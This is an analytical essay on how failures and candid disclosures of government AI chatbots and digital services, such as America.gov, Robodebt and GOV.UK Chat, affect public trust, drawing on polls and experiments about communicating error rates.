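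Unlike most cases, this one has a measure of trust from before the launch, but estimating the launch's effect from it would still be difficult. The survey's margin of error was 4.1 points, so the difference between it and a repeat of the same size would have a margin of nearly 6, or around 10 among Democrats or Republicans alone if each were about a third of the sample. Democrats' trust had also been falling by more than a point a month on average for two years, and midterm elections followed the launch within five weeks. A fall of three or four points by the end of the year would not show that the chatbot had reduced trust.

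On 5 October, six days after the launch, YouGov, another polling company, asked Americans how far they would trust a federal AI chatbot to answer questions about government services (*How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot*, 2026). The question was new, so there is no earlier figure to compare the result with, but it could serve as a baseline for later polls.

Opinions of the launch may have moved in different directions. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, shared the chatbot's statement about Biden's victory and welcomed "a straight answer" from the administration. For someone like Schiff, the chatbot did better than expected on Tuesday and confirmed old suspicions on Wednesday, while a Trump supporter may have had the same reactions in the reverse order.

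### Four kinds of failure

The table places the five launches by what officials promised the people who would use the system or be subject to it.

| Launch | Promise | Failure | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | Large | Outage, mostly repaired in two months | Enrolment passed the forecast, and opinion of the law fell and recovered |
| 2016 census | Large but specific | Outage of about two days | Slightly lower response, and trust in the bureau no lower four years later |
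| Robodebt | Small | Wrongful decisions over about four years | National trust almost flat from 2016 to 2019, with no earlier figure for the agency |
| MyCity chatbot | Moderate at launch, larger after the errors | Wrong advice, partly corrected | The city closed it after 22 months |
| America.gov | Very large | Changing answers that looked to many like political interference | A survey from before the launch but no comparable one since |

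An outage is the easiest failure to see and the easiest to put right. Everyone who tries the service knows it is not working, nobody acts on false information, and people can check for themselves when it returns. The repair gives them new evidence of competence to weigh against the outage. The recoveries after HealthCare.gov and the census are what one would expect if people keep something like a running tally of such evidence.

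People who receive wrong advice may never find out. An employer who took a share of the tips because the chatbot said it was allowed would have noticed nothing wrong, and the employees would have lost money. Without a record of who asked what, the city could not have warned them. Repairs are also hard to demonstrate, because a chatbot that gives ten right answers may still give a wrong one to the next person. The city's offer to improve the chatbot therefore required more patience from the public than repairing a website would.

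Wrongful decisions do the most harm because the people affected cannot go elsewhere. A business owner could ring the city instead of using MyCity's chatbot, but people who received a Robodebt notice could not ignore it. The government also defended the scheme for years while recipients and their lawyers argued that it was unlawful, which raised doubts about its own honesty and goodwill as well as its competence. The loss of trust probably fell mostly on people who depended on benefits, who are too few to change the result of a national poll.

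Suspected interference is a different problem because the answers need not be wrong. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 2020 election misinforms nobody, and the refusal may be reasonable on a site meant for passports and pensions. People's doubts are about who decides what the site may answer. More accurate answers would not remove those doubts, because they would not show who controls future answers. Publishing the system's instructions, with a dated list of changes, would help more. The assurance on America.gov that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers does not cover the White House, which is not a third party.

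### Why the five launches cannot settle the question

All five launches are famous because something went wrong, so they fill only the bad-outcome column of the two-by-two comparison of promises and outcomes. They cannot show how much trust an agency would have lost or gained if its service had worked.

Studying only well-known failures can also make overselling look like a cause of failure when it isn't. Suppose officials launch 100 systems with large promises and 100 with modest ones, and 20 of each fail, so the size of the promise has no effect on failure. Journalists watch the heavily promoted launches more closely and report 18 of their 20 failures, but only 6 of the other 20. Three quarters of the reported failures would then be oversold launches, and someone who studied them might conclude that overselling leads to failure. Similarly, the worst losses of trust may seem to follow the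 biggest promises only because pollsters ask about the biggest launches.

Comparing the cases with one another also does little to show how much a broken promise damages trust. HealthCare.gov is the clearest case of a large promise and Robodebt the clearest case of a small one, but the first failure was a website that did not load and the second was unlawful debts. Because Robodebt did far more harm, comparing the two would probably suggest, absurdly, that a large promise protects trust. The five cases also differ in country, period, politics, duration and the people affected, so there are more possible explanations than launches to test them on.

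The outcomes are not comparable either, since they include a poll on a health law, the response rate for a compulsory census, a general question about people in government and the closure of a chatbot. Only the bureau of statistics asked people whether they trusted the institution responsible both before and after a failure.

The cases still show that a failure can do serious damage even when officials haven't oversold the system, as Robodebt did. They are also evidence against the claim that breaking a large public promise usually causes lasting damage, whatever the failure. HealthCare.gov's enrolment and the bureau's reputation both recovered after officials fixed the fault quickly, and the census had kept the promise that mattered most to many people, which was about privacy.

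More plausibly, the damage depends mainly on how badly people are hurt, whether they can avoid the system, and how long officials defend it. These three factors occur together in the five cases, so we cannot tell which matters most. A bigger promise may add to the damage, but less than these factors do. The clearest sign that promises do separate damage is the fall in Obama's ratings for honesty, which was probably due more to the cancelled insurance plans than to the website.

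A fairer sample would include systems that worked and launches where officials volunteered bad news, as Estonian officials did about a flaw in the country's identity cards and British officials have about GOV.UK Chat. It would also include cases like Albania's Diella, where the promise was not fulfilled but the system never had the chance to fail.

America.gov may soon provide a better test than any of the five. Trump's order gave the White House budget office 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services, and the government promises on the site that people will be able to complete forms and renewals there by early 2027. A pollster could get a proper baseline by asking people now about the site, the agency that runs it and the federal government, then asking the same people again after the promised date. If the government opened the new services in some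 states before others, polling in the states still waiting would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons.

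## What telling people about an AI system's limits achieves

The White House mentioned the limits of America.gov only in the small print, but officials in Estonia and Britain have presented bad news more prominently. Whether this earns them trust depends partly on what they disclose, because some kinds of statement that seem candid contain very little information.

### What a calibrated claim contains

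Suppose a benefits office tests its chatbot and finds that it is right 90% of the time. If the office tells claimants that the chatbot is "right about nine times in ten", its statement is calibrated, because it matches the measured performance. If it tells them that the chatbot is "often wrong, so don't count on it", it is underpromising, or setting expectations below the evidence. Underpromising may produce some pleasant surprises, but it also misleads people. A claimant who believes this warning may wait an hour on the telephone to ask staff who make just as many mistakes.

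General ethics statements, such as "we use AI responsibly and fairly", describe an agency's principles, not its results. Legal disclaimers, such as "answers may be inaccurate and you are responsible for checking them", mainly determine who bears the loss. A calibrated claim, such as "answers are correct nine times in ten", differs from both because officials would have to rewrite it if the error rate doubled.

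Even an accurate overall figure can mislead. Here are invented results from a test of the same chatbot on 1,000 questions.

| Topic | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment dates | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| How to apply | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Part-time work | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All topics | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A claimant who asks about a part-time job faces three times the advertised error rate. The overall rate also depends on what people ask. If half of real questions were about part-time work and the rest were split evenly between the other topics, the same chatbot would be wrong 18% of the time.

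The kind of error matters as well. Suppose that payments would fall in 100 of the 200 questions about part-time work, and that the chatbot wrongly says "no change" in 50 of them. In the other 100, where payments would not change, it wrongly says that they will fall in 10. It then says "no change" 140 times, and 36% of those answers are wrong, compared with 17% of its warnings that payments will fall. Wrong "no change" answers lead people into debt, while wrong warnings may put them off taking a job. A claimant who knew this would check a "no change" answer before relying on it.

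She also needs to know who will correct a mistake. An office could say whether staff review the answers, how to report a wrong one, and whether it will ask for money back from someone its chatbot misled. A fuller statement would read: "In March we tested the chatbot on 1,000 real questions. On part-time work, 30 in every 100 answers were wrong, usually because they said that payments would not change. Ring us before you take a job. If you relied on a wrong answer and kept a copy, we will not make you repay."

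### Experiments on disclosing risks

No published experiment on government AI appears to have shown people a statement that detailed. The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues comes closest to measuring how disclosure affects institutional trust, though participants were told about risks other than error rates. After each description of a service, the 1,201 participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions.

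| Description of the service | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with its benefits and the state's dependence on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with its benefits and the difficulty of appealing | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with its benefits and its unexplained decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits, trust was half a point higher than with human staff. When they also read about any of the three risks, trust was about half a point lower than with human staff. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk then wanted the state to use less AI.

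Wuttke and colleagues compared each AI service with human staff, but an agency that has already decided to use AI would want to compare mentioning the risk with not mentioning it. Trust was about one point, or 0.7 standard deviations, lower when the risk was mentioned. Even if a public failure cut the silent agency's trust from 3.71 to 1, the lowest possible score, and left the candid agency's at 2.70, candour would often not make up for that loss. The candid agency's trust would be 1.70 points higher after a failure and 1.01 points lower without one, so candour would raise expected trust only if the chance of a public failure were above 37%.

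Most agencies would not face a loss like that, because the descriptions read more like an exposé than an official admission. In the tax version of the text about dependence, the state has laid off its human auditors and is "at the mercy of the AI system". In the text about appeals, overworked officials approve whatever the system proposes. The tax and welfare texts on dependence mention past systematic errors, but none of the texts includes an error rate. Participants also did not see a failure afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether candour protects trust when something goes wrong.

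Some of the loss of trust was also deserved. Citizens would be right to trust a government less once they knew it could not check or correct its own tax software. The remedy is to restore the auditors and the right of appeal, since better wording would not help.

The results for welfare were weaker. Trust in government was already low, at 2.97, among people who read about human staff taking four to six weeks to process an application. The texts about dependence and appeals lowered it by 0.24 and 0.20 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. People who already think a service is bad may lose less trust when they learn of an AI system's faults.

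### Ethics statements, explanations and warnings

Reassuring people about an agency's principles seems to achieve very little, and someone who distrusts an agency has little reason to believe its account of its own ethics. *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2023) reports two survey experiments that gave members of the Belgian public information about measures such as legal compliance, limits on data collection, human oversight and protection against discrimination. The information had little or no effect on trust in government AI projects or support for them. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government and in AI were much better predictors.

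Practical promises did slightly better in Japan, where *An experimental study of public trust in AI chatbots in the public sector* (Aoki, 2020) found that people trusted a planned government chatbot's answers a little more if officials said it would give quicker or more uniform replies. The topic had a larger effect, with people trusting the answers less on support for parents than on sorting household waste. Participants already seemed to expect less of the chatbot on difficult questions, much as the Norwegian residents did of Kommune-Kari.

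In Estonia, explaining a virtual assistant's individual answers had no detectable effect on people's intention to use such a service. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, asked 1,058 people to read about someone using an assistant to renew a passport and someone using one to get medical help. In some versions, the assistant explained its response in plain language. The explanation raised intention to use the service by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale in the passport case and 0.07 in the medical one. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the results make an effect larger than about 0.2 points unlikely.

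However, that analysis controlled for how useful people thought the assistant was, so if explanations made it seem more useful, the adjustment would have removed part of the explanations' effect. Alishani and Homburg measured willingness to use a chatbot, which is different from trust in the agency behind it. An explanation of one answer also does not show how often the answers are wrong.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested warnings about errors on a commercial type of tool, an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. It compared two versions, both 50% accurate, one designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid missing requests. People were more willing to accept the second, probably because ignoring a false alarm takes a moment, while finding a missed request means rereading the email.

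The researchers then tried several ways of preparing people for mistakes before they used the assistant, including a gauge that showed its accuracy and examples of how it worked. This preparation increased acceptance, which is encouraging for agencies because the participants went on to see the assistant make errors. But a missed meeting request in a trial costs nobody any money, and the researchers measured reactions to the assistant, not trust in an institution.

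The preference between the two versions among participants in Kocielnik and colleagues' study also suggests that a single accuracy figure leaves out the type of error, which they care about. In the Canadian survey experiment on errors in public services, by contrast, respondents reacted the same way to false accusations and missed fraud. Participants in Kocielnik and colleagues' study had to deal with the errors themselves, which may be why the type mattered to them.

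The British experiment by BIT tested four versions of a government chatbot. Two filled the top of the page, and one of those opened with a message about how it worked and the limits of AI advice. Comparing the people who had those two versions would isolate the effect of the message, but BIT published only combined results for the chatbot versions. Support for government AI increased among people who had a chatbot, but the published results don't show whether the warning affected the size of that increase.

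### Lessons from statistics and vaccines

Statisticians and health officials have had to admit uncertainty for much longer than managers of chatbots have. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and little when it was given as a numerical range.

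Telling people that a chatbot is wrong between 8 and 12 times in 100 may reduce their trust less than telling them that its "answers may sometimes be wrong", because a vague warning leaves them to imagine the size of the problem. But an unreliable service differs from an uncertain statistic. A newspaper reader loses nothing if the true migration figure is at the top of the published range, whereas a benefits claimant who gets a wrong answer may have to repay money.

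Vaccines are closer to the chatbot case because people bear the consequences themselves. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, comparing vague statements about a vaccine with statements that disclosed its good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

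This is strong evidence that a person can become more reluctant to use something while becoming more trusting of the body that offers it. Measuring only take-up would have made the candour look like a failure. An agency whose chatbot loses some users after an honest announcement about its limits may have gained trust without knowing it.

Petersen and colleagues found that bad news increased trust, while Wuttke and colleagues found that it reduced trust. The difference may come from who delivered the news. The vaccine experiments concerned what health authorities chose to disclose, so admitting a drawback was evidence of their honesty. In the British descriptions of government AI, no official admitted anything. Readers learned that the government had let a problem develop, which is evidence against its competence and perhaps its goodwill. Researchers could test this explanation by giving two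 groups the same account of an AI system's faults, attributing it to the agency for one group and to a journalist for the other. The faults in the British texts were also more alarming than a vaccine's side effects, so the source may not fully explain the difference.

Neither study followed people until something went wrong. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) came closer, using survey experiments with Americans on COVID-19 projections. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal of the projections could reduce that gain or even lower trust in science. Defenders of candour expect this pattern, in which an agency that sounds too sure is popular until the public sees that it was wrong. The findings may not carry over to a benefits office's chatbot, however, because forecasts of a new disease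 change more visibly than a chatbot's error rate, and the experiments measured trust in science rather than in a government office.

Openness about an AI system's limits may put some people off using an optional chatbot, as openness about a vaccine puts off some patients. It cannot reduce use of a fraud-scoring system, because people cannot opt out of being scored. But openness can still affect political support for the system and the trust of the people it scores, which may be why officials often say least about the systems that people cannot avoid.

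### Estonia announces a flaw before anyone exploits it

Estonia's government faced the same choice about candour with its identity card, which is not an AI system. Estonians use the card to sign documents, see their medical records and vote online. On 30 August 2017 an international group of researchers told the state's Information System Authority about a weakness in the card's chip. In theory, an attacker could use a card's public key to work out its secret key and sign documents as the owner.

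Six days later the prime minister, Jüri Ratas, and the head of the authority held a press conference. They said that the flaw affected about 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, that older cards and the mobile phone version were safe, and that they knew of no case of misuse. Online voting in local elections was due to begin a month later, and the government went ahead with it.

This was close to a calibrated claim. Officials gave the number of affected cards and their dates of issue, so people could work out whether they had one. They distinguished what an attacker could do in theory from what anyone had done. They also said a repair would follow, and a software update came that autumn. On the night of 3 November the government suspended the digital functions of affected cards that had not been updated, and owners then had until the end of March 2018 to install the update.

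People kept using digital government services. In the October 2017 local elections, about 32% of voters voted online, up from 21% in 2013. In parliamentary elections, the share rose from about 30% in 2015 to 44% in 2019.

These figures measure use, not trust, and online voting was already growing before the announcement. Some people voted with the mobile phone version, which had no flaw. The researchers planned to publish their work that autumn, so if the government had stayed silent, somebody else would have exposed the flaw within a few weeks. Slovakia and Spain had issued cards with the same weakness, so surveys of trust in all three countries before and after the news would have been a better test of how much the Estonian approach helped.

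Estonia's officials could also promise to remove the flaw completely, and they did. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten may improve, but nobody can name a date after which it will make no mistakes. Its managers have to persuade people to accept some errors, which is harder than asking them to wait for a repair.

### What Britain has published about GOV.UK Chat

The British government began publishing findings about GOV.UK Chat's errors more than two years before it released the chatbot in its app. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) described a trial with 1,000 invited users. Officials admitted that the answers were not accurate enough for the government's website and that the system had presented false information as fact in a few cases. They did not publish an error rate.

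They also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An agency's good reputation can therefore lead people to disbelieve its warnings that its own tool may be wrong. According to the review by Biały and colleagues, people's trust in medical AI may similarly come from their trust in the health system, as well as from how accurate they think the AI is.

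The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that early warnings about the chatbot's limits were not effective enough, whether they appeared in a short notice on the start page or on a separate page before users began. Some users thought answers could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought the information must be right because it came from GOV.UK, or that they could spot any mistake.

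The designers replaced the notices with timed messages in the chat, which users had to acknowledge or ask to hear more about. The messages explained that AI systems can invent information and state it confidently. After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the answers could be inaccurate, much higher than in earlier tests, although the earlier question was slightly different.

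The remaining fifth is a large group for a national service. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. If a tenth of them did so and a fifth of those misunderstood the warning, about 11,000 people would have been using it without realising that it could be wrong. The designers later shortened the warnings to fit a phone. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three introductory screens, one of which encourages users to check answers against the sources, but does not report how many people understand the new version.

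Britain published its first accuracy figures for its GOV.UK Chat chatbot in March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. Officials counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content, and said that "inaccurate" answers often covered only part of a question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 no answer.

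That account is much better than most of what the government has told users. The terms and conditions, in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), say that answers may be unreliable "in some exceptional cases" and make users responsible for checking them. DSIT, the ministry responsible, published a transparency record on the same day, also titled *GOV.UK Chat*. It lists inaccurate answers as a risk and describes the testing, but does not say how often they occur. The launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), says only that the chatbot was performing as well as in its recent pilot. By August, the designers were describing a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy".

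Whether 10% is small depends on how often people use the chatbot. In the app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or about four each. If each answer had a 10% chance of being inaccurate or incomplete, and errors were independent, someone who received four answers would have a 34% chance of at least one bad one. Many of these errors would be harmless omissions, but they would not be exceptional if they affected a third of users in a month.

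An average across all topics may also overstate how well the chatbot handles the subjects people ask about most. Tax was among the most popular subjects when the app version became available. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, tried the chatbot on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a useful answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the testers asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the chatbot said no. Tax may be due, because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

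The chatbot gave another answer that was only partly right when asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back a winter heating payment. It began with a confident "No", but the rule depends on total income, with a threshold of £35,000, so the answer would be wrong for a pensioner with enough other income. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a person in a hurry might read only the first line.

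LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller. It advised people to take screenshots of the answers. This is sensible, because the terms and conditions make users responsible for checking answers, and a taxpayer who relied on a wrong one would need evidence of what the chatbot had said.

Officials could publish how accurate the chatbot's answers are on each topic, since they already judge answers in some detail. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether answers rely only on official guidance, are factually correct and are complete. The developers also decided that a partial answer, or no answer, is better than a misleading one. Separate figures for false and incomplete answers would show taxpayers how often the chatbot gets something wrong and how often it leaves something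 out.

It is not known whether this openness has earned trust. In the March post, officials said they had measured users' trust but reported figures only for usefulness and satisfaction. In the app survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The analysis covered 45 responses, so each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. In the first trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents had found it useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Satisfaction looks much the same as before the improvements, but with samples this small, a real change of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

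Feedback suggested that the chatbot seemed more capable than users had expected from a government. Its designers said they had tried not to overstate what it could do. This fits the view that modest claims make pleasant surprise more likely, but the users may simply have had a low opinion of government technology, as many of the Norwegian residents had of chatbots.

Britain has been less open about AI tools that affect people with far more to lose. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), the campaign group Open Rights Group reported on software that the Home Office uses to summarise asylum cases and search policy documents. The group said that claimants are not told when AI has summarised their case. It also found that checks showed higher error rates in live use than in the pilot, and that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

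If the group is right, the pilot figures no longer describe the system, and officials who still quote them are overpromising. A GOV.UK Chat user can follow a link to check an answer, but an asylum claimant who does not know that a summary exists cannot look for mistakes in it. The duty to disclose should therefore be stronger for systems that produce such summaries.

### Does candour let officials off the hook?

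A serious objection to telling people about a system's limits is that people who expect errors may stop complaining about them. An agency that announces a 10% error rate might face less criticism than it deserves, and officials might prefer apologising in advance to fixing the system.

A field experiment in Mali supports part of this worry. Gottlieb (2016), in *Greater Expectations*, argued that citizens who underestimate what their government can and should do will judge politicians by too low a standard. In randomly chosen localities among the 95 studied, residents took a civics course on what local government could do and was responsible for. In survey experiments with 5,560 people, those in localities given the course were more willing to vote against politicians who performed badly. Villagers there were also more likely to challenge their leaders at a town meeting.

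An honest error rate can support accountability even when it lowers expectations, because it corrects a false belief, as the course in Mali did for people who expected too little of their government. The early users of GOV.UK Chat expected too much, because they assumed that a government website could not be wrong. People who think the chatbot is never wrong will not look for its mistakes, so they have nothing to complain about. Underpromising might weaken accountability, because it would persuade citizens that their government can do less than it can, as the Malians believed before the course.

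Telling people about an AI system's limits may also lower their predictions of how well it will perform without lowering their standards for how well it should perform, as news of poor performance did in James's experiment. Publishing an accuracy figure may even make complaints easier. If an office says that its chatbot is right 90% of the time and an auditor finds 80%, the office has fallen short of its own claim. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would be true at either level of accuracy, so the auditor couldn't use it to show that the office had fallen short.

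The wording of a warning matters, though. The British designers described errors as universal limitations of generative AI so that users would not see them as specific to GOV.UK Chat. This may teach people about the technology effectively, but it also implies that nobody in government could have done anything about the errors. If people's standards depend partly on what they believe is possible, as Larsen suggested, calling errors "unavoidable" might lower those standards, an effect the Malian study gives reason to fear.

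Some errors of this kind are avoidable in practice. Officials chose the AI model, the topics and the release date, and they raised the chatbot's accuracy from 76% to 90%, so more than half of its original errors were not inherent. They also accepted slower answers in return for greater accuracy. Under the post about the warnings, a commenter from Wirral Council asked whether it would be better to wait until the technology no longer invented information. The reply was that testing in the open would help the team find and fix problems. Citizens can reasonably dispute whether a 10% error rate is good enough for release, but only if officials present the release as a decision.

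An agency could meet the objection by publishing its chatbot's error rate along with a standard the chatbot has to meet. It might say that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, that the agency aims to halve this within a year, and that it will withdraw the chatbot from any topic where more than 20% of answers are wrong. Claimants would know what to expect today and what they are entitled to demand. Under this standard, the office in the invented test above would have to stop the chatbot answering questions about part-time work.
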